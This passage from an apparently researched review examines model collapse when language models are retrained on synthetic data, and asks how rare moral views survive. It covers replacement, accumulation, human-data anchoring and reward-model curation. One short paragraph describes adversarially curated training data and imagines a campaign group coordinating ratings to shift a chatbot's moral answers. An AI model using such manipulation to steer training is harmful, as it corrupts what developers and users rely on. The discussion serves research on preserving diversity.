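Suresh and colleagues proved the result for models that learn only the frequency of each word. They also tested it on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few words before it. They trained these on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia text, and sampled a million tokens in each generation. The share of the vocabulary that survived matched the prediction even for models that used several preceding words.

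Schaeffer and colleagues used the same kind of model to argue that total collapse is far off. The expected number of generations until only one item is left is proportional to the size of the dataset times the entropy of the original distribution. Public text contains around a quadrillion tokens, so they estimate that people could train trillions of models before noticing collapse begin.

That estimate is much less reassuring for a single moral question, which far fewer texts address. Biologists use the same mathematics, the Wright–Fisher process, to describe how gene variants disappear from a population. Their standard formula gives an average of about 1,100 generations until only one position is left among the 10,000 texts in the illustration, and few model families will go through that many. But if developers rebuilt a fine-tuning set from model outputs in each generation, and the set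 began with only one example of a position, that position would more likely than not be gone after two rounds.

The survival formula leaves out two ways a language model could differ from a frequency table. The model might combine ideas from different texts to express a position that no text in its training data contains. It might also learn rare positions poorly and express them less often than its training data do, which would be a bias rather than drift.

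### Average error and rare views

The bounds under accumulation mostly concern average error. Schaeffer and colleagues distinguish this from tail risk, the average loss on rare data alone. They note that nobody had connected the choice between replacing and accumulating data to measures other than average error. They expect models to lose some rare data, but say it is unclear how much and how quickly.

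The distinction matters less in the illustration, where each model learns only one number and its error is the error in the view's share. A language model's average loss covers everything it writes, so losing a 1% view barely changes it, as the earlier example shows. The average could stay within the bound while the view almost disappeared.

Dey and Donoho's result is stronger than a bound on the average because the same factor applies to every parameter of the model, including any that govern a rare view. But it holds only in the limit where the dataset is very large relative to the model. A view that appears in only a few dozen texts is far from that limit in a network with billions of parameters.

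An average over many runs can also be misleading. Xu and colleagues simulated replacement for a model that estimates the variance of a normal distribution, whose true value was 1, from 100 samples per generation. After 500 generations, the estimate had fallen to 0.05 or less in over 70% of the runs, so those models produced almost identical outputs. In a few other runs, the estimate grew so large that the average squared error exceeded 12,000. Looking only at the average would give the impression that estimates were much too large, although the typical run had lost nearly all its variety. Developers train one line of models, so the typical outcome matters more to them than the average.

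Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained a series of variational autoencoders, which compress images and generate new ones, on 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. Test error rose much more slowly when they accumulated data than when they replaced it, but it did rise, unlike in the language models. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them. If moral views behaved the same way, a model trained on accumulated data might be able to express a rare position but stop including it in its default answers. Faces are only an analogy, but the experiment shows that keeping all the old data does not guarantee that rare features stay in the outputs.

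All of these proofs also assume that nobody selects the outputs by their content. Dey and Donoho allow developers to weight some data points more than others, but only if a point's weight does not depend on its content. A quality filter or a reward model violates that condition. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave to future work both filtering by people, as in RLHF, and sampling at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer. These proofs therefore strongly support accumulation as a remedy for drift. But if selection works against a view, that view's share still falls under accumulation, only more slowly than under replacement, and how far it falls depends on how much human data developers keep adding.

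## What theory says about how much human data is needed

Human-data anchoring keeps the human share of the training data at a chosen level. Theorists disagree about how high that level must be, with answers from a tiny fraction to nearly all of the data. They make different assumptions about where the synthetic text comes from and count different outcomes as collapse.

### A condition that guarantees stability

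Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, studied a loop in which developers keep a fixed set of n real items. In each generation, they add λ × n items written by the latest model, drop the synthetic items from earlier generations, and continue training the same model on the mixture. The human share of the mixture is 1/(1 + λ), so half the data is human when λ = 1.

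The loop is stable if a model that starts close to θ*, the best possible parameters for the real data, moves back towards θ* from one generation to the next. The team proved that this happens if

λ × (1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

The other three quantities describe the model and the data:

- ε is the Wasserstein distance between the real data and the distribution that the model produces at θ*. It is 0 if the model can represent the real data perfectly.
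- α measures how sharply the average log-probability of real data falls as the parameters move away from θ*.
- L limits how much the curvature of the log-probability can change from one data point to another.

The proof bounds the factor by which an error in the parameters changes in one generation. This factor is at most x/(1 − x), where x is the left-hand side of the condition, so the error shrinks when x is below 1/2. With ε = 0, the condition requires a human share above two-thirds. The proof also requires Lε to be smaller than α, which keeps the bracket below 2, so a human share of 80% is always enough.

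A lower share of human data may also be enough, because the condition is sufficient but not known to be necessary. Suppose a model estimates the mean of a normal distribution from unlimited samples, and λ is the ratio of generated to human data. Each new estimate is a weighted average of the true mean and the previous estimate, so the error is multiplied by λ/(1 + λ) each round. With 10% human data, that factor is 0.9 and the error still shrinks to zero, although λ = 9 is far outside the condition. In the paper's image experiments, one model stayed stable when trained on equal numbers of real and generated small photographs, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. Some human data is necessary in general, because a normal distribution repeatedly fitted only to its own samples loses all its variance.

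Schaeffer and colleagues object that the theorem relies on each model starting from its predecessor's parameters, which keeps successive models close together. To their knowledge, no laboratory has trained a frontier model that way. The theorem also assumes that the model's samples enter the training set unfiltered, in which case a view with a 1% share would recover along with everything else.

### An error that more data cannot remove

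Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, came to a much gloomier conclusion. They returned to linear regression, but with a training set in which a share q of the data is synthetic and follows different weights from the real data. Let c² be the average squared gap between the outputs that the two sets of weights predict. When there is much more data than there are inputs, the test error is approximately

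σ²d/n + q²c²

where n is the total number of data points, and d and σ² have the same meaning as before. A model fitted to the mixture ends up with weights that lie a fraction q of the way from the real ones to the synthetic ones. That shift adds q²c² to the error, and collecting more data in the same proportions does not reduce it. The team calls this strong model collapse and concludes that developers can avoid it only by removing nearly all synthetic data.

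They write that this can happen when synthetic data makes up as little as 1% of the total. By the formula, the damage at that share would be small. With ten inputs, σ² = 1 and c² = 0.1, a synthetic share of 1% adds 0.00001 to the error, and the model would need a million data points before the ordinary sampling error fell to that level. At a synthetic share of 50%, the added error is 0.025, and the sampling error falls to that level at 400 data points. They also found that poor synthetic data can harm larger models more than smaller ones.

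The result depends on a source of synthetic data whose gap from the real data never closes. Dohmatob and colleagues also analysed a loop in which each new model, trained partly on real data, writes the next synthetic batch. When half the data is synthetic, the original c² shrinks to about a quarter of its previous value in each generation, and after enough generations the error again falls as the dataset grows. They doubt this is practical, because it takes a lot of real data and developers must be able to tell real data from synthetic. In their simulations, the loop still did worse than training on the real half alone.

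For moral views, it matters most whether the gap between the model and the human data closes. Sampling errors from one generation fade if human data keeps correcting the model. But a reward model that suppresses the starvation position in every generation reopens the gap each time.

### Fresh human data in every generation

Developers may be unable to reuse old human data, for example because privacy law lets people limit how long a platform keeps their information. He, Xu and Cheng (2025) analysed this case in *Recursive Learning Without Collapse*. In every generation, developers collect n new real items, have the previous model write m synthetic ones, and train with weight w on the real set and 1 − w on the synthetic set.

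Let k = n/m, and measure errors as multiples of the error of a model trained on n real items alone. The error in generation t is then

Eₜ = (1 − w)² × Eₜ₋₁ + w² + (1 − w)² × k

The first term is the error inherited from the previous model. The other two come from chance in the real and the synthetic samples. Over many generations the error settles at (w² + (1 − w)²k)/(2w − w²), which is smallest at

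w* = (√(k² + 4k) − k)/2

With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, the best weight on the real data, w*, is 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio. The error at the best weight, as a fraction of the error from real data alone, also equals w*, so it is always lower than without synthetic data. The synthetic items help because they carry information from earlier human data that the developers no longer have.

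Pooling the two sets gives each item the same weight, which is never optimal. If human items make up 10% of the mixture, the best weight for them is 28%, and the error settles at 0.28, compared with 0.53 under pooling. The formula for the best weight, w*, holds for normal distributions and a broad class of regression models. For a table of observed frequencies, the case closest to measuring the share of a moral view, it holds when the samples are large.

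He and colleagues also found that when the model estimates a variance, the error grows without limit if the weight on human data, w, is at or below 1 − √((m − 1)/(m + 1)), where m is the number of synthetic items. This threshold is about 1% for 100 synthetic items and 0.1% for 1,000, so a very small weight on human data is enough to keep the error from growing without limit. With a fixed weight and fixed sample sizes, the error still never falls to zero. If developers kept all the human data, the error would keep falling with every generation.

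The analysis assumes that each new human sample comes from the same distribution, which is doubtful for moral opinion over decades. Fresh human data would reflect changes in opinion, while the synthetic data would pull the model back towards older views.

### Why the answers differ

Schaeffer and colleagues describe two research teams that drew opposite conclusions from the same graph. Alemohammad and colleagues had trained an image generator on a growing set of real and generated faces. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues used "collapse" to mean error that grows without limit, so they concluded that accumulating data avoids it.

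The theoretical papers also define the term differently. The table compares them with the accumulation result.

| Work | Human data | Synthetic data | What counts as collapse | Human share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and colleagues | Same set in every generation | Written by the latest model | The model moves away from the real data, or its variance vanishes | 80% is always enough; less may be |
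| Dohmatob and colleagues | Fixed share of a growing dataset | From a source with a lasting gap | Error stops falling as data grow | Nearly 100% |
| He and colleagues | New set in every generation | Written by the latest model | Long-run error stays above some level however large the datasets | A small share, if weighted well |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | First set, kept for good | Written by all earlier models | Error grows without limit | No minimum; it may shrink towards zero |

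Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues count an error that levels off at a slightly higher value as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues do not. Much of the rest comes from different assumptions, above all about whether the gap between human and synthetic data closes over time.

Schaeffer and colleagues warn against reading the condition from Bertrand and colleagues as proof that models collapse unless human data remains a fixed share of the training data. They also note that frontier laboratories already hold large amounts of text from before synthetic data became common, which the laboratories could use to anchor their training without collecting new data.

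None of the definitions in the table concerns the loss of rare data, which is the kind of collapse closest to value narrowing.

### When someone chooses which outputs to keep

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) adds selection to the loop. People, or a reward model that stands in for them, choose which of a model's outputs enter the next training set. The model then moves towards the outputs that best satisfy those preferences. Outputs that the reward does not favour become less common with every generation, even if they were common at the start.

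This effect can be strong. Suppose the scorer in the earlier rejection-sampling example now favours the starvation position, so that position wins three out of four comparisons with the common view. If each new set of answers replaces the old one, the position grows from 1% of the training data to more than half in 11 generations.

Ferbach and colleagues also proved stability results for the loop with any positive fraction of real data in every generation. A stable loop can still produce outputs that differ from the human distribution. In their experiments on toy data and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the procedure amplified the reward model's biases.

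*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports similar experiments on CIFAR-10. The curators preferred airplanes most, and the model produced more and more of them. Adding real images moved the outputs back towards the real mix of classes, but a limited amount of real data was not enough when an attacker manipulated the choices. Something similar could happen if a campaign group organized its members to rate a chatbot's answers to moral questions.

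Researchers have since questioned other assumptions of this theory. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* criticizes its focus on one isolated model, since models often train on text from other models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) allows people's preferences to change in response to the model's outputs. Real data still stabilizes the loop in that analysis, and the researchers give a method for choosing the weight and composition of that data. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn’t Have to Collapse* proposes choosing outputs with several reward functions instead of one.

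### A view with a 1% share under selection

None of these papers calculates how much human data is needed to protect a rare moral view. The following calculation is an illustration, not a published result. It ignores drift and assumes the retention factor s is the same in every generation.

Suppose 1% of the original human texts take the starvation position. Let x be the position's share of the training data divided by that original 1%, so x starts at 1. A model trained on this data expresses the position at a level of s × x.

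Under replacement, x is s^k after k generations, so with s = 0.8 about 11% of the original share is left after ten.

Under accumulation, suppose each generation adds a batch as large as the original data. Before the nth synthetic batch arrives, the set holds n batches with an average level of xₙ₋₁. The new batch has a level of s × xₙ₋₁, so

xₙ = (n × xₙ₋₁ + s × xₙ₋₁)/(n + 1) = xₙ₋₁ × (n + s)/(n + 1)

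With s = 0.8, the level is 66% after ten generations and 43% after 100. The decline slows but never stops, and each further halving takes about 32 times as many generations as the last.

With human-data anchoring, a share ρ of the training data is human text with the original level of 1, and the rest comes from the latest model:

xₜ₊₁ = ρ + (1 − ρ) × s × xₜ

The level stops changing when xₜ₊₁ = xₜ, which gives

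x* = ρ/(1 − (1 − ρ)s)

With s = 0.8, the level settles at 36% if a tenth of the data is human and at 83% if half of it is. To find the human share needed for a target level R, set x* = R and solve for ρ:

ρ = R(1 − s)/(1 − Rs)

The table gives the position's level in the training data as a percentage of its original share. Keeping that level at 90% requires about 64% human data at s = 0.8 but only 15% at s = 0.98.

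| Retention factor s | Replace, 10 generations | Accumulate, 10 generations | Accumulate, 100 generations | 10% human data, long run | 50% human data, long run | Human share needed to keep 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 34% | 11% | 18% | 67% | 82% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 66% | 43% | 36% | 83% | 64% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 90% | 81% | 69% | 95% | 31% |
| 0.98 | 82% | 96% | 92% | 85% | 98% | 15% |

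A small human share can do worse than accumulation for a long time. For about the first 240 generations at s = 0.8, accumulation keeps more of the position than a 10% human share does. This is because much of the accumulated data dates from early generations and has passed through the selection only a few times, whereas the latest model wrote 90% of the data in the anchored loop. Developers could also keep all the old synthetic data while holding the human share at ρ. The level would then settle at the same value, x*, but more slowly.

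These percentages refer to the training data. The model's answers express the position at s times its level in the data, so if s = 0.8 and the data keeps 90% of the original level, the answers keep 72%. Even a model trained only on human text would express the position at 80% of its original level.

Developers can raise ρ without collecting more human text by giving each human text more weight. If human texts make up 10% of the data, reaching an effective share of 64% means counting each one about 16 times as heavily as a synthetic text. He and colleagues' formula recommends a much lower share, 28%, because it deals only with chance errors. A heavier weight reduces the effect of selection but makes the result depend more on which human texts happened to be sampled.

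If the reward favours a position, s is above 1. At s = 1.2, a human share above about 17% holds the position at a higher but stable level. With a smaller human share, the position keeps growing until it is no longer rare and the formula stops applying.

### Measuring s

The amount of human data needed depends mostly on s, which has no general value. The value of s can differ between views on the same question, since a reward model might penalize "always wrong" heavily and "rarely wrong" not at all. It may also change as a view becomes rarer. Developers would therefore have to measure s separately for each view, by training a model on data in which they know the view's share and counting how often the model expresses it.

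Small differences in s take many samples to detect. For a view with a 1% share, distinguishing s = 0.8 from s = 1 takes about 18,000 sampled answers to a single question, with the usual 5% error rate and 80% power. Distinguishing 0.98 from 1 takes nearly two million. Researchers could raise the view's share in a test dataset to make differences easier to detect, but s might not be the same at the higher share.

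### Which human texts

The formula also assumes that the human texts contain the position at its original share in every generation. That may not hold when people write with AI assistance, even if no filter or reward model is used. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models users who decide how much effort to spend telling an AI what they want. Those with common preferences accept the default output, those with less common ones spend some effort, and those with the most unusual ones work without the AI. On average, a user's output is closer to the population mean than the user's own preference is.

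When the next model trains on these outputs, the default becomes more uniform, and it takes more effort to get anything else. If everyone uses the AI and all preferences fall within some limit, all outputs can become identical after a finite number of generations, even if the AI learns perfectly. The option to work without AI preserves some variety. In simulations by Castro and colleagues, adding human-written data in each generation also slowed the loss of variety, and data reflecting the most distinctive preferences helped most. They mention an earlier finding by Dohmatob and others that when generated data lacks rare cases, real data restores performance only if it covers those cases.

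The illustration supports similar advice. At s = 0.8 and a human share of 10%, the starvation position would stay at 1% of the training data if it appeared in 2.8% of the human texts instead of 1%. Choosing texts this way takes far less human data than raising the human share to 64%, but developers would have to know which views are becoming less common and by how much. If they overrepresented a view in the same way when nothing was suppressing it, its share would rise to 2.8% and stay there.

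## Retraining experiments that measured loss and text diversity

Researchers have also run the retraining loop with actual language models. They used small models because each generation requires another training run, and they mostly measured loss on held-out text or how varied the model's writing was.

### Stories, replaced or kept

Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained a GPT-2 model with 9 million parameters and three Llama 2 models with 12, 42 and about 125 million. The original data was TinyStories, 470 million tokens of short stories at a kindergarten reading level. In each generation, the latest model wrote a new set of the same size. The team either replaced the old data with this set or added the set to it, then trained a new model from scratch with one pass through the result.

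The table gives the loss on held-out TinyStories text. The models sampled at temperature 1.0 unless the table lists another value. A dash means the paper gives no figure for that run.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, all from the latest model, size matched | Generation 4, replace | Generation 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.18 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
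| The same, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | – | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| The same, a fifth of the data | 2.56 | 2.28 | 2.91 | 3.21 | 3.72 |
| Llama 2, 12M | 2.06 | 1.94 | – | 2.72 | – |
| Llama 2, 42M | 1.90 | 1.76 | – | 2.52 | – |
| Llama 2, 125M | 1.71 | 1.59 | – | 2.23 | – |

Ten generations of replacement raised the smallest model's perplexity from about 6 to 18 at a temperature of 1.0, and to about 19,000 at 0.3.

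Accumulation also gives each new model more text than replacement does, which could explain its advantage. To check, the team tried the growing, all-synthetic training set from their regression analysis. With this set, the small GPT-2 had a loss of 2.18 at generation 4, so the extra text accounts for about a third of the 0.65 gap between replacing and accumulating, and the older data accounts for the rest. The split was the same in the run with a fifth of the data. Under accumulation, the loss fell below its starting value, probably because one pass through four times as much text means more training steps.

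With accumulation, sampling at a temperature of 0.3 gave almost the same loss as sampling at 1.0, even though the lower temperature favours common continuations in every generation. This is weak evidence that less common views survive, because the loss hardly changes when a view is missing, as the starvation example showed. If the low temperature removed a view that began at 1% of the training set from every synthetic batch, its share would fall to 0.25% by generation 4, and a loss reported to two decimal places would not show the change.

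GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was already synthetic. The shift from human to model writing happened before generation 1, so the experiment could not measure how much damage it did. That shift may matter a good deal, because when the same team replaced data in a chain of models that generate molecular shapes, most of the damage came in the first generation trained on synthetic data. The held-out stories also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a low loss means a model still writes like them. If those two models never expressed a position, keeping their stories in the training data forever would not add it.

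The team's face generators did learn from real photographs, but they also stopped producing glasses under accumulation. The researchers suspect that such details take up a shrinking part of the space from which the model samples new faces. They noticed the change by looking at the pictures and did not count how many faces had glasses. For the stories, they report only loss values and a few samples, so minor story elements could have disappeared in a similar way without being noticed.

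### A fixed training budget

Training on all the accumulated data takes more compute with each generation. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) kept all the data but trained each model on a random sample of constant size. They compared this with replacement and full accumulation in five settings: estimating a normal distribution, estimating an arbitrary density, linear regression, pretraining on TinyStories, and fine-tuning on instructions.

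The fine-tuning experiments used Google's Gemma 2 models and HelpSteer2, an instruction-following dataset from Nvidia with about 12,500 examples. Models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters were trained over ten generations. Loss on held-out data rose when each generation's data replaced the earlier data, and stayed stable when all the data accumulated.

In all five settings, the loss with the fixed budget was between those of the other two regimes. The paper is less clear about the long run. Kazdan and colleagues describe "slow and gradual" degradation in the abstract, but they write in the body that the loss typically levels off at a higher value than with full accumulation.

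With a fixed budget, accumulation also no longer guarantees that every model trains on all the original texts. By the tenth generation, the original data is a tenth of the stored data, so each original text has a one-in-ten chance of entering the training sample. If ten of the 12,500 original examples expressed a position, there would be a 35% chance that the tenth model trained on none of them. It could then learn the position only from text written by earlier models. The originals would remain in storage, though, so a later model could still train on them.

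Kazdan and colleagues also tested whether the amount of real data or its share matters more. They fine-tuned the smallest Gemma 2 on HelpSteer2, had it write 100,000 answers, and then trained the original model on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. Both the amount and the share affected the loss. Taken alone, the amount explained 59% of the variation and the share 34%. With 1,024 real examples or fewer, adding a little synthetic data lowered the loss. When real data was plentiful, adding synthetic data almost always made it worse, and some purely real datasets did better than mixtures containing ten times as many real examples.

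The team used only answers shorter than 512 tokens, which left just over 55,000 of the 100,000. The filter selected by length, not opinion, but it may have removed a larger share of the answers that set out several moral positions, because those tend to be long.

### How large a synthetic share does damage

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, combined accumulation with a steady supply of new human text. They ran every chain five times, for 20 generations each. The first model learned from 8,000 human posts. In each generation, 4,000 new posts entered a growing pool, a share r of them written by the latest model and the rest by people. The next model then learned from 4,000 posts drawn from the pool. For each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh base model, one of four with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

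They scored 250 generated texts per generation, using a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to rate quality and the average embedding distance between texts to measure diversity. On a collection of tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed in chains with a synthetic share of 1/16, but fell more at 1/8 and more again at 1/4. From 1/2 upward, the declines were all of similar size.

Other sources of human text gave different results. Quality and diversity fell relative to the first generation with one of the two Reddit collections, but fell little with the other. Results for Wikipedia paragraphs were worst at intermediate synthetic shares, which the researchers tentatively attribute to an interaction between the models' biases and the human text. A synthetic share that is safe for tweets may therefore not be safe for other text.

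The result at 1/16 is good news for the text, but a rare view could have suffered badly without changing that result. By the formula for human-data anchoring, a view with a retention factor of 0.5 would keep about 97% of its original share of the training data when 15/16 of that data is human. But every model in the chain, including the first, would express it only about half as often as people do. Kovač and colleagues divide each score by its value in the first generation, so on their scale the view would appear 97% intact.

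Rare views can still lose share on the plateau from 1/2 upward. The same view would settle at two-thirds of its original share if half the data were human, and would keep falling if there were no new human posts.

### Which human text holds up best

To find out why the datasets behaved so differently, Kovač and colleagues divided four of them into 800 clusters of similar texts. They ran two chains on each cluster, one with a synthetic share of 1/8 and one with 1/4, for a total of 1,600 chains. Then they used regression to relate six properties of the human texts to the loss of quality and diversity over the 20 generations.

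Clusters with a more varied vocabulary lost more quality and diversity. This was the most consistent result, significant in 11 of the 18 regressions. Semantic diversity, the average embedding distance between the human texts, tended to have the opposite effect, though the evidence is weaker. Across all the data, higher semantic diversity was associated with a smaller loss of quality but had almost no relation to the loss of diversity. Within each dataset, it was associated with a smaller loss of diversity, though not always significantly. Higher-quality human texts also degraded less.

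If this pattern extends to opinions, human data that covers many ideas in plain words would preserve the range of views better than data that only has a varied vocabulary. But embeddings reflect topic more than stance, so a set of posts about football, taxes and gardening would score as more diverse than a set covering every position on eating animals.

The researchers then trained chains on Wikipedia paragraphs, Reddit posts and tweets together. The properties of the human text in one domain rarely affected what the models wrote in another: only three of the 21 significant effects crossed domains. Developers who hope to preserve the moral views in a model's conversations may therefore get little help from human-written encyclopedia text, however much of it they keep. (Chains trained on US senators' tweets also shifted in political lean, which belongs with the experiments on opinions in the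 next section.)

### Text from several models

Developers who cannot get more human text might use synthetic text from several models instead of one. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this over a single round of fine-tuning. They took a dataset of about 15,000 questions with human answers and had either one Llama 3.1 model or four models from different developers write new answers. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version.

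The researchers measured how narrow the outputs were by computing the original, untuned model's perplexity on the tuned model's answers. Lower perplexity means more predictable answers. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.30 before tuning, 1.26 after tuning on answers from one model, 1.38 with four models and 2.68 with human answers. Mixing sources therefore widened the outputs, but closed only about 6% of the gap between the untuned model and the model tuned on human answers. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it closed between 5% and 18%, depending on the size of the models that wrote the answers. Both models also predicted human text better after tuning on mixed sources than after tuning on a single source.

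Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, followed groups of models over ten generations. They made 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small pretrained model, either OPT-125M or GPT-2, and fine-tuned each copy on its own random portion of 800,000 tokens from Wikipedia. After each generation they pooled and shuffled the models' outputs and divided them among the models as the next training data. The total amount of data was the same for every group, so each model in a group of 16 trained on only about 50,000 tokens.

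The single model had the lowest perplexity on real Wikipedia text at first, but its perplexity rose quickly. Averaged over all ten generations, groups of four did best. Groups of 16 began badly and then improved. Longer chains needed more models to get the best average. This remained true when 10% of each new training set was original text and when the researchers varied the sampling temperature. In their tests, the number of models had a larger effect than either change.

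Hodel and West liken their groups to models that serve particular communities, but random portions of Wikipedia do not differ in outlook the way communities do, and no model in a group had anything distinctive to preserve. Four commercial assistants differ more, but may still avoid the same positions. Mixing sources can restore a missing moral view only if at least one of the models expresses it, and neither study checked for that.

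### More varied words, fewer constructions

In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) repeatedly trained five models, with between 124 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on their own outputs. In each of 11 generations, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens, and Liu fine-tuned it on those texts alone. The text changed in a more complicated way than in most accounts of model collapse, which describe it as getting blander throughout.

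By the last generation, the number of different words in a 100-word stretch of GPT-2's text had risen from 89 to 98. Connectives such as "however" and "moreover" had become 126% more frequent, and hedges such as "perhaps" 44% more frequent. Question marks had fallen by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%. The model's perplexity on its own text had fallen from 41 to 13, meaning the text had become more predictable to the model even though its vocabulary appeared more varied.

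Liu's explanation is structural depth, the number of nested grammatical relations a construction needs. Across the five models, depth predicted a feature's decline better than rarity did, with a rank correlation of 0.54 for depth and 0.23 for rarity. When Liu instead fine-tuned GPT-2 on fresh human text in every generation, the pattern disappeared.

The finding is far from settled. The correlation was not statistically significant for GPT-2 alone, and it was weak in three shorter runs with different random seeds. In one of the larger models, question marks became more common. All the prompts were also openings of statements, which discourages questions from the start.

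If Liu is right, whether a view persists might depend as much on how hard it is to state as on how rare it is. The starvation position includes a condition, "even if you will starve", and many moral positions have similar qualifications. A model that lost such constructions could keep the blunt version of a view and drop the qualified one. However, Liu did not look at content, and the evidence is mixed. Subjunctives halved in GPT-2's text, but adverbial clauses, the type in the starvation example, held steady. The increase in hedging also makes views harder to measure, because text full of "perhaps" can sound open to several positions without expressing any more of them.

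### Why these experiments cannot track a rare position

There is good evidence that keeping old data helps preserve the average quality of text. The pretraining evidence comes from models of at most about 125 million parameters that learned to write children's stories. The fine-tuning evidence extends to models of 27 billion parameters over ten generations.

None of the experiments recorded which moral views the original data contained or how common each was, and without a view's starting share nobody can calculate its retention factor. Children's stories and encyclopedia paragraphs seldom express a position on a moral question. Tweets and Reddit posts often do, but Kovač and colleagues labelled only properties such as quality and, for the senators' tweets, political lean.

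The diversity scores would not have revealed the loss either. In a sample of 250 texts, a 1% position appears two or three times on average. If those texts were 0.1 further from the others than the others are from one another, they would raise the average embedding distance by about 0.002. Random differences between samples could easily hide the change if those texts disappeared.

The chains run by Kovač and colleagues produced enough text for a better test. At a synthetic share of 1/4, each generation produced 1,000 posts, or 5,000 across the five repeated runs, just over the 4,700 needed to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. If the researchers had planted a known position in 1% of the human posts and labelled every generated post, they could have seen roughly whether its share halved.

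## Retraining experiments that measured political, social and value content

Four research teams have tracked properties closer to moral views than loss or word variety: the political lean of tweets and news articles, gender stereotypes in biographies, and traits such as cynicism about people. None of them tracked the share of a rare moral position. In most of their experiments, training a model on its own output seems to have moved its content towards what the starting model already tended to write.

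### Senators' tweets moved towards neutral

Kovač and colleagues ran a loop on tweets by US senators that already included two of the countermeasures, accumulating data and adding new human posts in every generation.

They collected 94,878 tweets from 2021 and had a judge model, Llama 3.3 70B, rate each one from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right). They used the ratings to split the tweets into left-wing and right-wing groups, then mixed the groups into five datasets with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% left-wing tweets. Each dataset served as the human text for its own set of chains.

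The generated tweets became more neutral over the generations. When the human tweets leaned strongly to one side, the average ended up nearer the centre. When they leaned moderately left, it ended up further left, and when they leaned moderately right, it ended up on the left. A set of tweets scored 10 and 90 in equal numbers has the same average as a set scored 50 throughout, so the team also sorted the tweets into eight bins. The share of neutral tweets grew, the shares of strongly left and strongly right tweets shrank, and the shares of milder ones stayed about the same. The share of non-political tweets barely grew, so the models still wrote about politics but took sides less often. The shift to the left was clearer when neutral tweets were left out. Kovač and colleagues suggest that there are two tendencies, one towards neutral text and one towards left-wing text.

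They do not state what share of the new posts was synthetic in these runs, but the size of the dataset suggests it may have been about half or more. A chain of 20 generations needs 8,000 human posts at the start and up to 4,000 more for each later generation. If the two parts of the dataset were about equal, each held some 47,000 tweets, and a chain that used only one part would have run out of unused human posts at a lower synthetic share. In a different test, which divided the same tweets by quality, the team ran only synthetic shares of 3/4 and above because they lacked data. A high share would fit the formula for human-data anchoring, in which a view settles at 40% of its original share when a quarter of the data is human and the retention factor is 0.5.

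The judge may explain part of the result. Kovač and colleagues compared its quality ratings with human ratings of stories (the correlation was about 0.52) but report no such check for political lean. Because the same judge rated every generation, a constant slant in its ratings could not have produced a trend, but the judge could have mistaken a change in style for a change in opinion. Senators' tweets name bills, opponents and slogans. If a small model's tweets become vaguer, a judge that relies on such cues has less evidence and may default to a score of exactly 50, and the share of tweets with that score rose steadily. The tweets would then have become less explicit without necessarily changing position, although readers who cannot tell which side a tweet takes still don't see the view. The senators' party membership is public and could have provided an independent check.

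The sampling settings used to generate the tweets may have mattered more. The team used a temperature of 1.5, which makes rare tokens more likely, but combined it with a min-p of 0.2, which discards every token less than a fifth as likely as the most likely one. If one token has a 99% chance and another has 1%, the second is always discarded, even after the high temperature has raised its chances. If a strongly partisan tweet depended on such a token, its retention factor would be zero in every generation, and only the human posts would keep it in the data.

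### Political news and GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, found movement in the opposite direction with an older model. They chose 1,518 articles published by US news outlets between 2012 and 2018, with 506 each from outlets that the ratings organization AllSides classed as left, centre and right. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the articles and then for ten generations on its own output. To produce each synthetic dataset, they split the original articles into 64-token blocks and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens.

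Political lean was measured with a classifier trained on articles labelled by their outlet's rating. Its F1 score on articles it had not seen was 0.92, where 1 means no errors. A model with no lean should have produced equal numbers of left, centre and right articles from this balanced set. GPT-2's articles leaned right, and more so with each generation.

Prompting GPT-2 with balanced human articles did not stop the shift. In the main test of lean, GPT-2 always picked the most likely next token, which is the strongest selection that sampling can apply, and each generation's data replaced the last. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about drift. The classifier that measured lean may also have partly detected house style, because its labels describe outlets rather than articles, and GPT-2's later output probably did not closely resemble any outlet's writing.

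Wang and colleagues explain the shift by splitting a model's parameters into a biased and an unbiased part. If the training step points along the biased part, the bias grows even when the training data is balanced, unless something in the training objective counteracts it. This nearly restates what it means for bias to grow, since nobody can observe the two parts directly. Their simulation is more informative. They estimated a distribution with a mean of 0.5, but weighted each data point by the probability that a biased earlier model, with a mean of 0.6, gave it. Each generation then repeated the procedure on its predecessor's output, using its predecessor's probabilities as weights. The estimates moved towards 0.6 and became narrower every time. Without the weights, they did not shift.

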